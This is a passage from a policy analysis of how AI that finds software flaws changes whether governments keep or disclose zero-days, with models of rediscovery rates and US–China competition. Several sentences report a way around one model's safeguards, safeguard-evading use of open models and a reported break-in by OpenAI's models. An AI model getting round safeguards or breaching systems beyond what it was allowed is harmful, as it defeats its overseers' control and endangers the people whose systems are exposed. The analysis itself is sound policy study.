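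Some of the gap comes from the way Ablon and Bogart calculated their figure. If other people found 5.7% of the flaws every year, the average flaw would stay secret for about 17 years, not 6.9. In their separate survival analysis of the 127 exploits with suitable records, half had become public within 5.07 years. That implies a rate of about 12.8% a year, almost the same as the overall rate in *Taking Stock*. A quarter had become public within 1.51 years, which implies about 17% a year for new flaws.

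The 5.7% figure is lower partly because it is a median, so a few years with many rediscoveries hardly affect it. The survival analysis also excluded flaws that may never be fixed because vendors no longer maintain the products. For an agency deciding what to do with a new flaw in a current product, 13% to 17% a year is a better estimate from the RAND data than 5.7%.

Exploits that are sold may have much shorter lives. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, who put the average lifespan closer to one year. Ablon and Bogart's data partly support his estimate, since the few flaws that their group bought from outsiders lasted 1.4 years on average. A seller may have several customers, and each use of an exploit gives someone a chance to notice it.

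Neither study measured how often two hostile states hold the same secret flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that the RAND study measured how often flaws become public, whereas critics of retention worry that a rival state will find the same flaw and keep it secret. If a Russian agency had found one of the group's flaws and kept quiet, the records would still have counted it as secret.

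### Half-lives before and after AI

A half-life, the time after which someone else has found half of a stock of secret flaws, makes these rates easier to compare. If the yearly rate stays constant, the half-life in years is

ln(0.5) / ln(1 − r)

The table applies this formula to the example flaw that earns $10 million a year. It also shows the yearly cost of retaining that flaw, which is the right side of the condition.

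| Basis | Rediscovery rate | Half-life | Yearly cost of retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, median year | 5.7% a year | 11.8 years | $5.9 million |
| Herr and colleagues, all software | 12.7% a year | 5.1 years | $13.1 million |
| Round figure, close to the Android rate | 20% a year | 3.1 years | $20.5 million |
| Illustration of a large effect from AI | 20% a month | 3.1 months | $273 million |

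The 20% monthly rate in the last row is an assumption, not a measurement. At that rate, others would find 93% of the flaws within a year. The cost rises even more steeply than that percentage because the agency has to replace each lost flaw to keep the benefit, and each replacement brings a new risk of attack. Even if exploits cost nothing, keeping flaws secret would be worthwhile only if fewer than about one in 130 new finders were hostile.

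The number of published flaws gives a more cautious estimate. Epoch AI's count for November 2026 was 4.3 times the monthly average for 2025. If secret flaws were also discovered 4.3 times as fast, the share discovered within a year would rise from 5.7% to about 22%, or from 12.7% to about 44%. The half-lives would be 2.7 and 1.2 years. A rate of 20% a month would require discovery to be roughly 20 to 45 times as fast as before AI. But the count covers all kinds of flaws, and AI may have had a larger or smaller effect on the discovery of those that intelligence services keep.

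Ablon and Bogart gave a reason to expect a larger effect. They noted that researchers using the same search techniques could find many of the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. Millions of people now have access to the same few AI models. Old flaws are also less likely to stay secret than their age suggests. In *The day after the zero-days*, Provos (2026) describes a faulty comparison of two numbers that he added to the operating system OpenBSD in November 1998. Human reviewers missed it for almost three decades before AI exposed it.

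To measure the overlap directly, researchers could give two models the same code and compare what they find. Suppose one model finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The owner of the first model should assume that a rival with the second knows 40% of the flaws the first one found. The test would need budgets and instructions similar to those of a real search, since a model that runs longer will find more.

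### When two states face the same choice

The discussion so far has taken the rediscovery rate as given, but a rival state also decides whether to keep or disclose the flaws it finds. Ablon, in the slides for a talk on *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, calls one's own side Blue and its adversaries Red. If Red also knows a flaw, Blue can protect itself by disclosing it. If only Blue knows it, Blue loses a weapon by disclosing it and takes nothing from Red. Blue therefore has reason to disclose when the flaws known to each side largely overlap, and to keep its flaws secret when few do.

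In 2010, Moore, Friedman and Procaccia modeled the choice as a game between two states. A simple game of this kind needs three more symbols. Let o be the overlap, the chance that the other state has found the same flaw. Let L be the yearly harm to one's own country if the other state uses the flaw against it. Let k be all other yearly losses from keeping the flaw secret, such as those from criminals, thieves and the price of the exploit.

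If the other state stockpiles its flaws, keeping a flaw earns v and costs k, plus L in the cases where both hold it. Retention pays if v > k + oL. If the other state discloses everything it finds, any flaw that both had found already has a patch. The ones that remain are exclusive, so retention pays whenever v > k. For two similar states, this gives three outcomes:

| Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|
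| v is greater than k + oL | Both stockpile |
| v lies between k and k + oL | One stockpiles and the other discloses |
| v is less than k | Both disclose |

Suppose v is $10 million, k is $4 million, L is $30 million and the overlap is 10%. Since k + oL is $7 million, less than v, both states stockpile. Each then gains a net $6 million a year from every flaw it keeps, but loses $30 million to every flaw the other keeps. If they keep equal numbers of flaws, each is $24 million worse off per flaw than if both had disclosed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither state can escape it by disclosing alone, because it would give up its own weapons and remain exposed to most of the other side's.

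If AI raised the overlap to 60%, k + oL would be $22 million, and at least one state would do better to disclose. The other would still do better to stockpile, because its rival's disclosures would remove the flaws that were dangerous to keep. A state that depends more on computers would probably disclose first, because its L is larger.

Greater overlap between the two states therefore never leads both to disclose in this game. Both will disclose only if the danger from everyone else, k, rises. If criminals with the same AI tools raised k from $4 million to $12 million, both states would disclose, even without an agreement and whatever they thought of each other.

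The game simplifies real competition in at least two ways. It assumes that disclosure leads to a quick patch and that both states use the same software. If only one state uses a product, the other has no defensive reason to disclose a flaw in it.

### The argument that AI ends NOBUS

American officials used the term NOBUS ("nobody but us") for flaws they thought only the United States could find or use. In the model, NOBUS is the assumption that r and o are close to zero. Under that assumption, the agency can keep a flaw secret for years at almost no risk to its own country.

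Chang Che argues that AI removes the basis for this assumption, because anyone with a good model might now find a flaw that once took specialists months or years. According to InternetUA, his ChinaTalk essay says that China adopted much the same strategy when it made vulnerabilities a national security resource, so both countries are losing the benefit of secrecy. Nicole Perlroth told him that NOBUS is dead and that people should fix every flaw as soon as they find it. She also expects that the brokers who resell flaws to governments will disappear, because a government has no reason to pay millions for a flaw that a $450 model can find.

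The model supports the main point if AI raises the rediscovery rate, r, as much as Che and Perlroth expect. But Perlroth's point about price partly weakens it, because cheaper search also lowers the cost, C, so a state needs less use from each flaw to cover its costs. An agency that lost its best flaw every few months might not mind if it could find another for a few hundred dollars. It would still have to accept the danger to its own country from each flaw it kept.

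The argument is strongest for flaws that a state saves for a war. If others find 5.7% of such flaws a year, a flaw kept for an emergency two years away has an 89% chance of still being secret. At 20% a year the chance is 64%, and at 20% a month it is about 0.5%. Recorded Future still thinks China is building such a stockpile, because China's observed use of zero-days has fallen since 2023 while its capacity to find flaws has grown. The fall in observed use is weak evidence of a stockpile, since it could also mean that Chinese hackers have become harder to detect. But if Recorded Future is right, Beijing either expects a much lower rediscovery rate than Perlroth does or plans to replace its flaws continually.

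Healey and Daniel also want American retention to change, but the wider claim that secrecy no longer pays faces several objections.

### Using a flaw at once

An agency can benefit from a flaw without keeping it for long. Suppose it uses the example flaw for one week and then discloses it. Even at 20% a month, the expected harm from the delay is about $5 million. The exploit costs another $2 million, so any operation worth more than about $7 million would justify waiting. AI would then shorten the time agencies keep flaws secret from years to weeks, but not end the practice.

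Attackers often act before the public knows of a flaw. IT Brief New Zealand reports that in July 2026 more than 80% of the exploits tracked by the Zero Day Clock project were for flaws that were unknown or undisclosed at the time of the attack. This figure doesn't show how long the attackers had known about the flaws, because it counts one kept secret for five years the same as one found that morning.

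The shift towards early attacks also began before AI could find new flaws. Firefly's *Claude Mythos and the Zero-Day Math That Doesn't Add Up* cites figures from Google's threat analysts that put the average time from patch to exploitation at 63 days in 2018 and about five in 2023. By 2024, the average attack came before the patch.

A state that relies on using flaws quickly needs a steady supply of them. In 2017, Ablon and Bogart thought that a few spare flaws for each product might be enough. If 5.7% of secret flaws become known each year, a single flaw has a 97% chance of staying secret for six months. If 20% become known each month, an agency would need ten flaws to have a 95% chance that at least one stayed secret that long, and its own country would be exposed to all ten.

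Agencies would also have to write exploits faster. The group in the RAND study took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. If others found 20% of the flaws each month, they would find about 15% in those 22 days. AI that writes exploits in hours would prevent most of this loss, so it would help agencies that want to keep using secret flaws as well as people who want to fix them.

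### Slow patching

Slow patching weakens the case for secrecy as well as the case for disclosure. When the agency discloses a vulnerability, it gives up less because it can still attack targets that have not patched, but it also protects less because many machines at home remain unpatched. In the model, v and H both fall.

A state has good reason to disclose a vulnerability if its own networks update quickly and its targets' networks update slowly. If the reverse is true, disclosure gives the state little protection and costs it access to targets that install the patch. China is closer to this second case if the slow patching of its PHP servers was typical. Better patching at home would then give Beijing a stronger reason to disclose.

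Some flaws never get a patch. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if the vendor no longer maintains the product, and *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists unsupported older systems among the growing risks. Disclosing such a flaw helps owners who can replace or disconnect the system, but it also informs attackers, so H, the harm that disclosure prevents, could be close to zero or negative.

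AI could also increase H for ordinary products. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) expects that widespread flaws, more than deception, will again cause most incidents. He recalls that in January 2003 his investment bank cut itself off from the internet for a week because of the SQL Slammer worm. If one flaw can again disrupt thousands of organisations at once, keeping it secret becomes more dangerous, even if others rediscover flaws no faster than before.

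### A stronger model than anyone else's

NOBUS could still hold for a state whose AI finds flaws that other models miss. Suppose the leading state finds 1,000 flaws and its rival finds 200, including 150 that the leader also found. The rival has then found 15% of the leader's flaws, while the leader has found 75% of the rival's. With the earlier values of v, k and L, the leader's threshold k + oL is $8.5 million, so it keeps its $10 million flaws. The rival's threshold is $26.5 million, so it does better to disclose. The same advance in AI can therefore encourage the leader to stockpile and the rival to disclose.

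This advantage lasts only as long as the lead. In the UK AI Security Institute's latest tests, Moonshot was only about four months behind Anthropic. Companies can add some delay by restricting access, though the delay Z.ai imposed was short compared with a four-month lead. Axios reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and at first gave access only to selected security partners.

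A leader could respond by keeping each flaw secret for about as long as its lead lasts, then disclosing it. In the example, four months of use would earn about $3.3 million, which would cover the $2 million exploit but leave only about $1.3 million to offset additional risk. The leader would also have to estimate its lead correctly, and could overestimate it if a rival has a stronger, unreleased model.

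### What training value changes

An agency that already has the full report on a flaw can use it to train AI whether it keeps the flaw secret or discloses it, because the report is still useful for training after the flaw is patched and public. Training therefore adds the same value to both choices and gives the agency no further reason for secrecy.

What remains is the benefit of stopping rivals from training on the same flaw, or of keeping it for a secret test of one's own models. If this benefit is worth e a year, the condition becomes

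v + e > raH + (r + p)C

At a rediscovery rate of 12.7%, the right side was $13.1 million and v was $10 million, so the agency should have disclosed the flaw. An e above $3.1 million a year would reverse that decision. A complete exploit chain for a phone could conceivably be worth that much, but an ordinary crash almost certainly isn't, since rivals have plenty of substitutes. At a rediscovery rate of 20% a month, e would have to exceed $263 million a year to justify keeping a single flaw secret.

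Training value is therefore a much better reason to collect reports than to restrict publication. A government that wanted training data could require vendors to send it full technical details and still let every disclosure go ahead on schedule. It would keep T and avoid raH, the expected harm from leaving the flaw unpatched. If a government also restricts publication, the flaws' value for attack or a wish to protect users until a patch is ready explains the restriction better than AI training does.

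## How the United States and China compete over AI that finds vulnerabilities

Since April 2026, officials and executives in the United States and China have talked at length about AI that finds software flaws, but much less about who should be told of those flaws. A government that restricted disclosure to build its AI would have connected the two subjects, at least in its own planning, which is a reason to look for that connection in each side's statements and actions.

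### What 360, Tencent and Z.ai claim to have found

The cybersecurity firm 360 made the first large Chinese claim in the weeks around the announcement of Mythos Preview. It said its system, in which several AI agents share the work of finding flaws, had found close to 1,000. More than 50 were high-severity flaws in products such as Windows, Microsoft Office and Android, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. 360 also won the revived Tianfu Cup, and says the system helped find about half of the flaws it identified there.

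Outsiders can partly check two of the claims because the flaws have CVE identifiers. 360 says its agent took minutes to find a critical Office flaw that had gone unnoticed for about eight years. The company also claimed to have found a flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, but Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with that discovery. This casts doubt on 360's claim but doesn't disprove it, because 360 might have found the same flaw independently and reported it later.

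Benincasa, who analysed the company's Chinese-language announcements, thinks the system is significant but doesn't match the reasoning ability that Anthropic describes in Mythos. He compares it to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of a search instead of running the whole search on its own. He told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Insurance Journal, that even if 360 has exaggerated, AI in China is becoming "something closer to a scalable engine for vulnerability research".

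At a Beijing conference on 24 June, 360 presented a tool called Tulongfeng and raised its count to 3,432 flaws. The Chinese government had confirmed 105 of them, or about 3%, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"*, although officials may have examined only some of the flaws. Officials need a flaw's details to confirm it, so the figure also suggests that flaws found by a Chinese company's AI reach the state. It doesn't show which agency received them, whose products they affected or whether the vendors had already released patches.

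Other Chinese companies have similar systems. Tencent's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026), published two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, describes flaws that the company found with its own team of AI agents. In August Z.ai opened a disclosure site and said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high or critical. Axios reports that some were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.ai's claim should be easier to check than a number in a speech, since the maintainers of those projects know which reports they received.

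### Where China's rules send a flaw found by AI

China's 2021 regulations apply the same rules to flaws found by AI as to any others, so the duty to report depends on whose product contains the flaw. The table shows how these rules apply to a Chinese company that uses AI to find a flaw.

| Where the flaw is | Must the company report it to the industry ministry? | Other ways it could reach the state |
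|---|---|---|
| The company's own product | Yes, within two days | Not needed |
| Another Chinese vendor's product | No, but encouraged | The vendor must report it within two days of learning of it |
| A foreign product, such as Office | No, but encouraged; it may tell the foreign vendor | The foreign vendor's own duty if it does business in China, a hacking contest, or a quota for the intelligence ministry's database |
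| Open-source code inside the company's own product | Probably yes, as a vendor | Pressure of the kind Alibaba Cloud faced over Log4j |

360 could therefore have reported the Office flaw to Microsoft alone without breaking Article 7. But if it demonstrated the flaw at the Tianfu Cup, the contest rules would have required it to tell the police as well. If Z.ai sells a product that includes Linux, it probably has to report the Linux flaws to the ministry. Otherwise, it may tell the maintainers alone.

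Z.ai has also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. A maintainer in Europe who accepts would get free reports, but Z.ai would learn of the flaws too, and the regulations encourage it to report them to the authorities. Maintainers can avoid this by running one of Z.ai's open-weight models on their own machines.

### American limits on the strongest models

American companies began restricting their best cyber models before the government required it. Anthropic said that limiting the release of Mythos Preview would let defenders secure the most important systems before similar models became widely available. In May, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a limited preview of a specialised model for vetted defenders. On 9 June, Anthropic released two closely related models. Fable 5 was available to anyone and had safeguards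 against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 was available only to trusted partners.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To comply, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the order as the first export control aimed at specific AI models. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

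The government's reason for the order is uncertain. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details, and that it understood the concern to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that it had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* (ICTbusiness) reports that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

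Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed ten days before the ban, had set up a less restrictive arrangement. Under the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies measure the cyber skills of AI models through a classified process, and the director of the NSA decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access and work with it to choose which trusted partners get the model early.

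Under the order, the government gets a model up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners", not up to 30 days before its public release, as many news reports say. Agencies could therefore have the model before any outside company that would use it for defence. The order also rules out a compulsory licence, but the June ban showed that the government could take a model off the market under other powers.

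Officials finished the AI model evaluation framework in secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that AI companies went to Washington on 4 August to review a draft that the White House did not plan to publish. Fortune (2026) adds that the public doesn't know the threshold for a covered model or who the trusted partners are. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

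The order requires conditions on how the government may use the models it receives, but those conditions are not public either. They may or may not allow the NSA to search foreign or American products for flaws during the 30 days. Any new flaw the agency found this way would normally enter the equities process, but a contract with the developer could restrict disclosure, as a contract for a purchased hacking tool can.

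### Reports that the NSA uses Mythos

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported on 19 April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, citing two unnamed people. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk and was trying to stop its contractors from using the company's products. Axios could not establish what the agency used the model for. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*US security agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026).

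Later reports were more specific, but they need separate assessments.

| Reported use | Original source | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA has access to Mythos | Two unnamed people, in Axios | Well supported; later accounts from an official and a senator fit it |
| It looks for flaws in Microsoft software | A press report relayed by eWeek | Plausible, but the NSA has not confirmed it |
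| Mythos broke into US classified systems in a test | One unnamed official, in an Associated Press report; a senator citing the NSA's head | Good evidence of a test, weaker evidence of how much it breached |
| The NSA uses it for offensive operations | Unnamed people, in the Financial Times | A single report that leaves live use unclear |

Senator Mark Warner made the classified-systems story public on 11 June, when he told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and Cyber Command. The NSA declined to comment, according to the Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek. The Next Web (2026) notes that this was an authorised exercise and that there was no claim an outsider had compromised a real system. Rudd has not published the results, so "almost all" rests on Warner's recollection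 of a private conversation.

Several articles on offensive use repeat a single source, a June Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries like China or Iran. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* relays the same story, and neither article adds a source of its own. It remains unclear whether the engineers take part in live operations or only customise the model and set it up.

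That customisation could be relevant to the training claim because it might include fine-tuning the model on vulnerabilities that the NSA has kept secret. It might also just mean connecting Mythos to the agency's tools and secure networks, which any new customer would need. None of these reports describes training on secret flaws, but such an arrangement would make that training practical for the United States without changing its disclosure rules.

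The Microsoft tests described in eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* raise a more immediate question about retention. If the NSA finds a new Windows flaw with Mythos, it has to decide whether to tell Microsoft or keep the flaw secret. Microsoft may well find the flaw itself within weeks, because it joined Project Glasswing at its launch and can run the same model on its own source code.

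### How each side's secrecy becomes the other's argument

360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, gave his June speech while the ban on Fable 5 was still in force. He called Mythos the equivalent of "cyber-nuclear weapons" and said China needed an equal deterrent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*. He warned that without one, China would face "one-sided transparency", in which Americans could scan Chinese systems for flaws while China remained blind. He presented the ban as proof that Washington wanted a monopoly. Washington lifted the ban six days after the speech, but his argument still applied to Mythos 5, which Chinese companies could not get.

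Zhou put the gap between the best Chinese and Western models at 20 to 30 percent, and said China could not wait for its models to catch up before looking for flaws. His company, 360, therefore combines several models with conventional tools and the knowledge of its security staff. He has a commercial interest in this argument because 360 sells security products to Chinese companies and the government. He also sits on China's top political advisory body (Quartz, 2026). His speech is therefore better evidence of what industry tells the government than of what the government has decided.

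The nuclear comparison fits AI systems that find flaws better than it fits individual flaws. A country can display a missile and still have it afterwards, but if it reveals a secret flaw to make a threat credible, the other side will patch the flaw. A country can, however, advertise an AI system that keeps finding new flaws, which is roughly what Zhou did. His point about transparency is stronger, although it mainly supports defence. China could scan its own systems and repair the flaws it found, which would require a good model but not secrecy about the results.

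The danger he described is realistic. A small team in California used AI to build a worm that could have compromised millions of accounts on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, according to AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*.

In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, made a similar argument in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

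Chen also criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and called AI an "international public good". He did not mention China's own use of AI for cyberattacks or the unpublished flaws that his ministry collects. An American reader could reasonably question the second omission, given his objection to closed models.

Arguments on the American side focus on the reporting rules, as Zhou's speech focuses on restricted models. Benincasa argues that China's security companies work so closely with the state that better vulnerability discovery can lead "more directly into offensive use". In OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment*, the analyst Emilio Iasiello goes further, taking 360's announcement as a sign that Beijing considers automated flaw-finding a national capability worth state investment. He expects it to benefit attackers far more than defenders. But 360 is a company promoting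 a product, and the confirmation of about 100 flaws is not evidence of state funding.

Each side therefore has grounds for concern, because Chinese companies cannot use the strongest American models and American vendors cannot tell which of their unpatched flaws Chinese agencies know about. Neither side can easily reassure the other, because the steps it takes to protect its own networks look to outsiders much like preparations for attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that China worries "security" may become a tool to restrict its technology. He also thought both governments were developing a more realistic and shared view of the risks.

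The rivalry seems to have served more to justify these programmes than to cause them. 360 and Tencent already had working systems when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so they cannot have built them in response, and China's reporting rules were almost five years old by then. The clearest case of competition changing a policy is in the United States, where an earlier draft of the executive order gave the government 90 days to review a new model. The White House cut this to 30 out of concern for competitiveness with China, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*. The cut did not affect the disclosure of flaws.

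### Statements that connect AI with disclosure

Most of these statements are about what AI can do. The Decoder's report of Zhou's June speech includes no proposal to restrict disclosure, although he had earlier said that vulnerabilities were strategic resources that should stay in China. Martin's account of Chen's article includes no such proposal either. The American executive order covers both subjects in separate sections. One creates the vulnerability clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle, and the other arranges early access to models. The order does not direct agencies to train models on the clearinghouse's reports.

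Benincasa does connect the two subjects, but describes AI finding flaws that then reach government hackers, which is the reverse of the training claim. None of these statements includes the claim that the flaws flow back into AI. Their silence is only weak evidence against a secret programme, since officials would be unlikely to announce one. But Zhou's and Chen's statements don't support the training claim, because they are about something else.

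### Whether buyers will make Chinese vendors more open

In *Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?*, Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, expects better AI to weaken secrecy in China. Once models like Mythos are widely available, she argues, customers everywhere will be able to look for flaws in the products they buy. A vendor could no longer count on hiding a back door, and its inside knowledge of the product would matter less. Since every product has flaws, customers would judge vendors by how openly and quickly they fixed those flaws.

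China's requirement to report vulnerabilities to the government early would then put Chinese vendors at a commercial disadvantage. Eoyang thinks they will have to adopt public reporting channels, bug bounties and regular updates, or lose market share. In return, she wants the United States to assess products individually instead of banning them because they come from China.

In a note in the same article, an editor objects that a later model might create back doors that today's models cannot find, and that a vendor can change a product after the sale through software updates. A customer would have to repeat the scan after every update, with a model at least as good as the attacker's. The editor adds that many American bans also protect domestic industry, so they could remain even if Chinese products proved secure.

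Mosk found that Chinese vendors' disclosures rose after April. This offers some support for Eoyang's argument, but better AI tools could explain the rise even if customers applied no pressure. Eoyang also exaggerates how closed these companies are now. Huawei issues its own CVE records, and the 2021 regulations require vendors to keep a channel open for reports.

A larger gap in her argument is that market pressure cannot release a vendor from its legal duty to report flaws to the ministry. It can reward faster patches, which would shorten the time in which a Chinese agency could exploit a flaw. But a vendor can still tell the ministry about a flaw within two days, patch it a week later and then publish a full notice. The process would look open to customers because they would not see the report to the ministry.

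A foreign customer might respond by asking Chinese vendors to tell it about each flaw when they tell the ministry. This could be difficult because China limits the sharing of undisclosed flaws with overseas organisations, and a vendor that privately gave a foreign bank the details before releasing a patch might break those rules. Whether Chinese vendors start to offer such warnings, and whether the authorities let them, would test Eoyang's prediction better than the number of flaws the vendors publish.

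Her argument also depends on who the customers are. A telecoms company can afford to scan its routers and can threaten to change supplier, but someone who buys a cheap home router probably won't do either. Customers of Chinese vendors have no influence over flaws that Chinese researchers find in American software.

### Open-weight models and the copying of American ones

Chinese companies have weakened any advantage from secrecy by giving away strong models. Z.ai accepts that it cannot control how people use or change GLM-5.3 once they have the weights. If a Chinese agency uses such a model to find flaws, an American agency or a software vendor can run it on the same code and find many of the same flaws. The model alone would not give the Chinese agency an advantage, but the agency could keep one by spending more on the search, adding better tools or examining code that others do not have.

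Open weights also reduce the one-sidedness that Zhou complains about, and not only for China. Axios reports that Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models after the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. Attackers benefit too. The week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, researchers at Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

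Chinese developers also copy abilities from closed American models. In April the White House accused China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to extract the abilities of American models through distillation. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Next Web, three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. MiniMax had more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek more than 150,000.

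These figures do not show that anyone copied Mythos. Moonshot's exchanges concentrated on coding, computer vision and reasoning for AI agents, and DeepSeek's on logic and alignment. Fraudulent accounts on Anthropic's public service would not have had access to Mythos Preview. But better coding and reasoning help a model find flaws, so the copying could have indirectly improved Chinese models' cyber skills. It would also have given Chinese companies a way to progress without secret vulnerability reports.

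Restrictions on access can delay this kind of copying, because a company cannot train on the answers of a model it cannot query. They are less effective at keeping people in China from using publicly sold American models. Martin reports that in September Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to run what the company called an "autonomous vulnerability research program". The group, which included two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, found several zero-days in a major security product.

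The delay has been short so far. In April, Anthropic's chief executive suggested that Chinese or open-source developers could match Mythos within six to twelve months, according to SecurityWeek. Moonshot's October model matched Mythos 5 in British tests after about four months.

Distillation copies a model's general skill much more readily than it copies an agency's list of flaws. The NSA could therefore lose its lead in AI and still know of flaws that no Chinese model had found. If a Chinese ministry trained a model on secret reports, publishing the weights would give foreigners some of the skill the model had learned, and perhaps details of the flaws. To keep that advantage, the ministry would have to withhold the model, whereas Chinese companies are known for releasing open-weight models.

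## Whether limits on secret vulnerabilities and cyber AI could be verified

Since 2015, governments have agreed on several international texts about software flaws, hacking tools and, most recently, AI. All are voluntary, and none provides for outside verification that a state handles the flaws it knows about as it promised.

### International norms and codes since 2015

The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), traces the most influential rules on state behaviour in cyberspace to talks among government experts in 2014 and 2015. Under one of their eleven norms, 13(j), states "should encourage responsible reporting of" vulnerabilities in information and communications technology and share information about remedies. The American and Chinese presidents both endorsed the experts' report, according to China-US Focus.

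In 2021 another expert group's report to the United Nations explained the norm in more detail. It stressed fixing flaws quickly and recommended coordinated disclosure. It added that states "could consider" impartial legal frameworks for handling flaws, curbs on their sale, and legal protection for researchers.

Some participants in UN talks wanted to address secret stockpiles of vulnerabilities, and a marked-up draft on the Cyber Policy Portal records concern about them and about the lack of defined disclosure processes. But in July 2025 negotiators excluded or deferred a proposal to make vulnerability disclosure a confidence-building measure, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*. China complained that a paragraph on commercial hacking tools ignored states, which it considered the major source of the threat. The United Nations'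 *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) reaffirmed the eleven norms as voluntary and non-binding.

The talks now have a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session in July 2026. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* explains that the forum works by consensus, so any state can block a decision, and that it will review its working methods every five years. States vetoed 50 of the first 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, including operators and researchers with relevant expertise. Two working groups were due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026.

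France and Britain launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to address the trade in spyware, exploits and hacking services. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) commits states to defining an evaluation process for decisions about discovered vulnerabilities. A state could meet this commitment with a process that kept every flaw secret. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes in *Next phase of Pall Mall Process begins* that the code also doesn't require governments to notify vendors when they buy or exploit zero-days. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that 27 countries had signed the code by July 2026. The process does not cover tools that governments build themselves, and the code has no enforcement mechanism. Alexandra Paulus, a German security researcher, told Panagiotopoulos that many governments consider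 these tools important to national security and are unlikely to accept such a mechanism.

Signatories of the Paris Call of 9 November 2026 on advanced AI promise a common framework for evaluating models, with particular attention to misuse in areas such as cyber, and better sharing of information about serious incidents. The Call does not mention vulnerabilities that governments keep secret. Companies agree to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate", which is the closest any of these texts comes to inspection. Such evaluation would not cover a model that an intelligence agency built for itself.

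Official versions of the Paris Call differ on verification. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the urgent tasks, while the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word. The Dutch version names nine states and nine companies as signatories, and the Canadian one names six states and ten companies. Neither list includes the United States or China. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the declaration lacks teeth.

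### Whether China and the United States follow the UN norm

China and the United States can both claim to follow norm 13(j), under which states should encourage the reporting of flaws but need not report every flaw their own agencies find. China's regulations require vendors to fix flaws and encourage finders to notify vendors, and the American charter favours disclosure.

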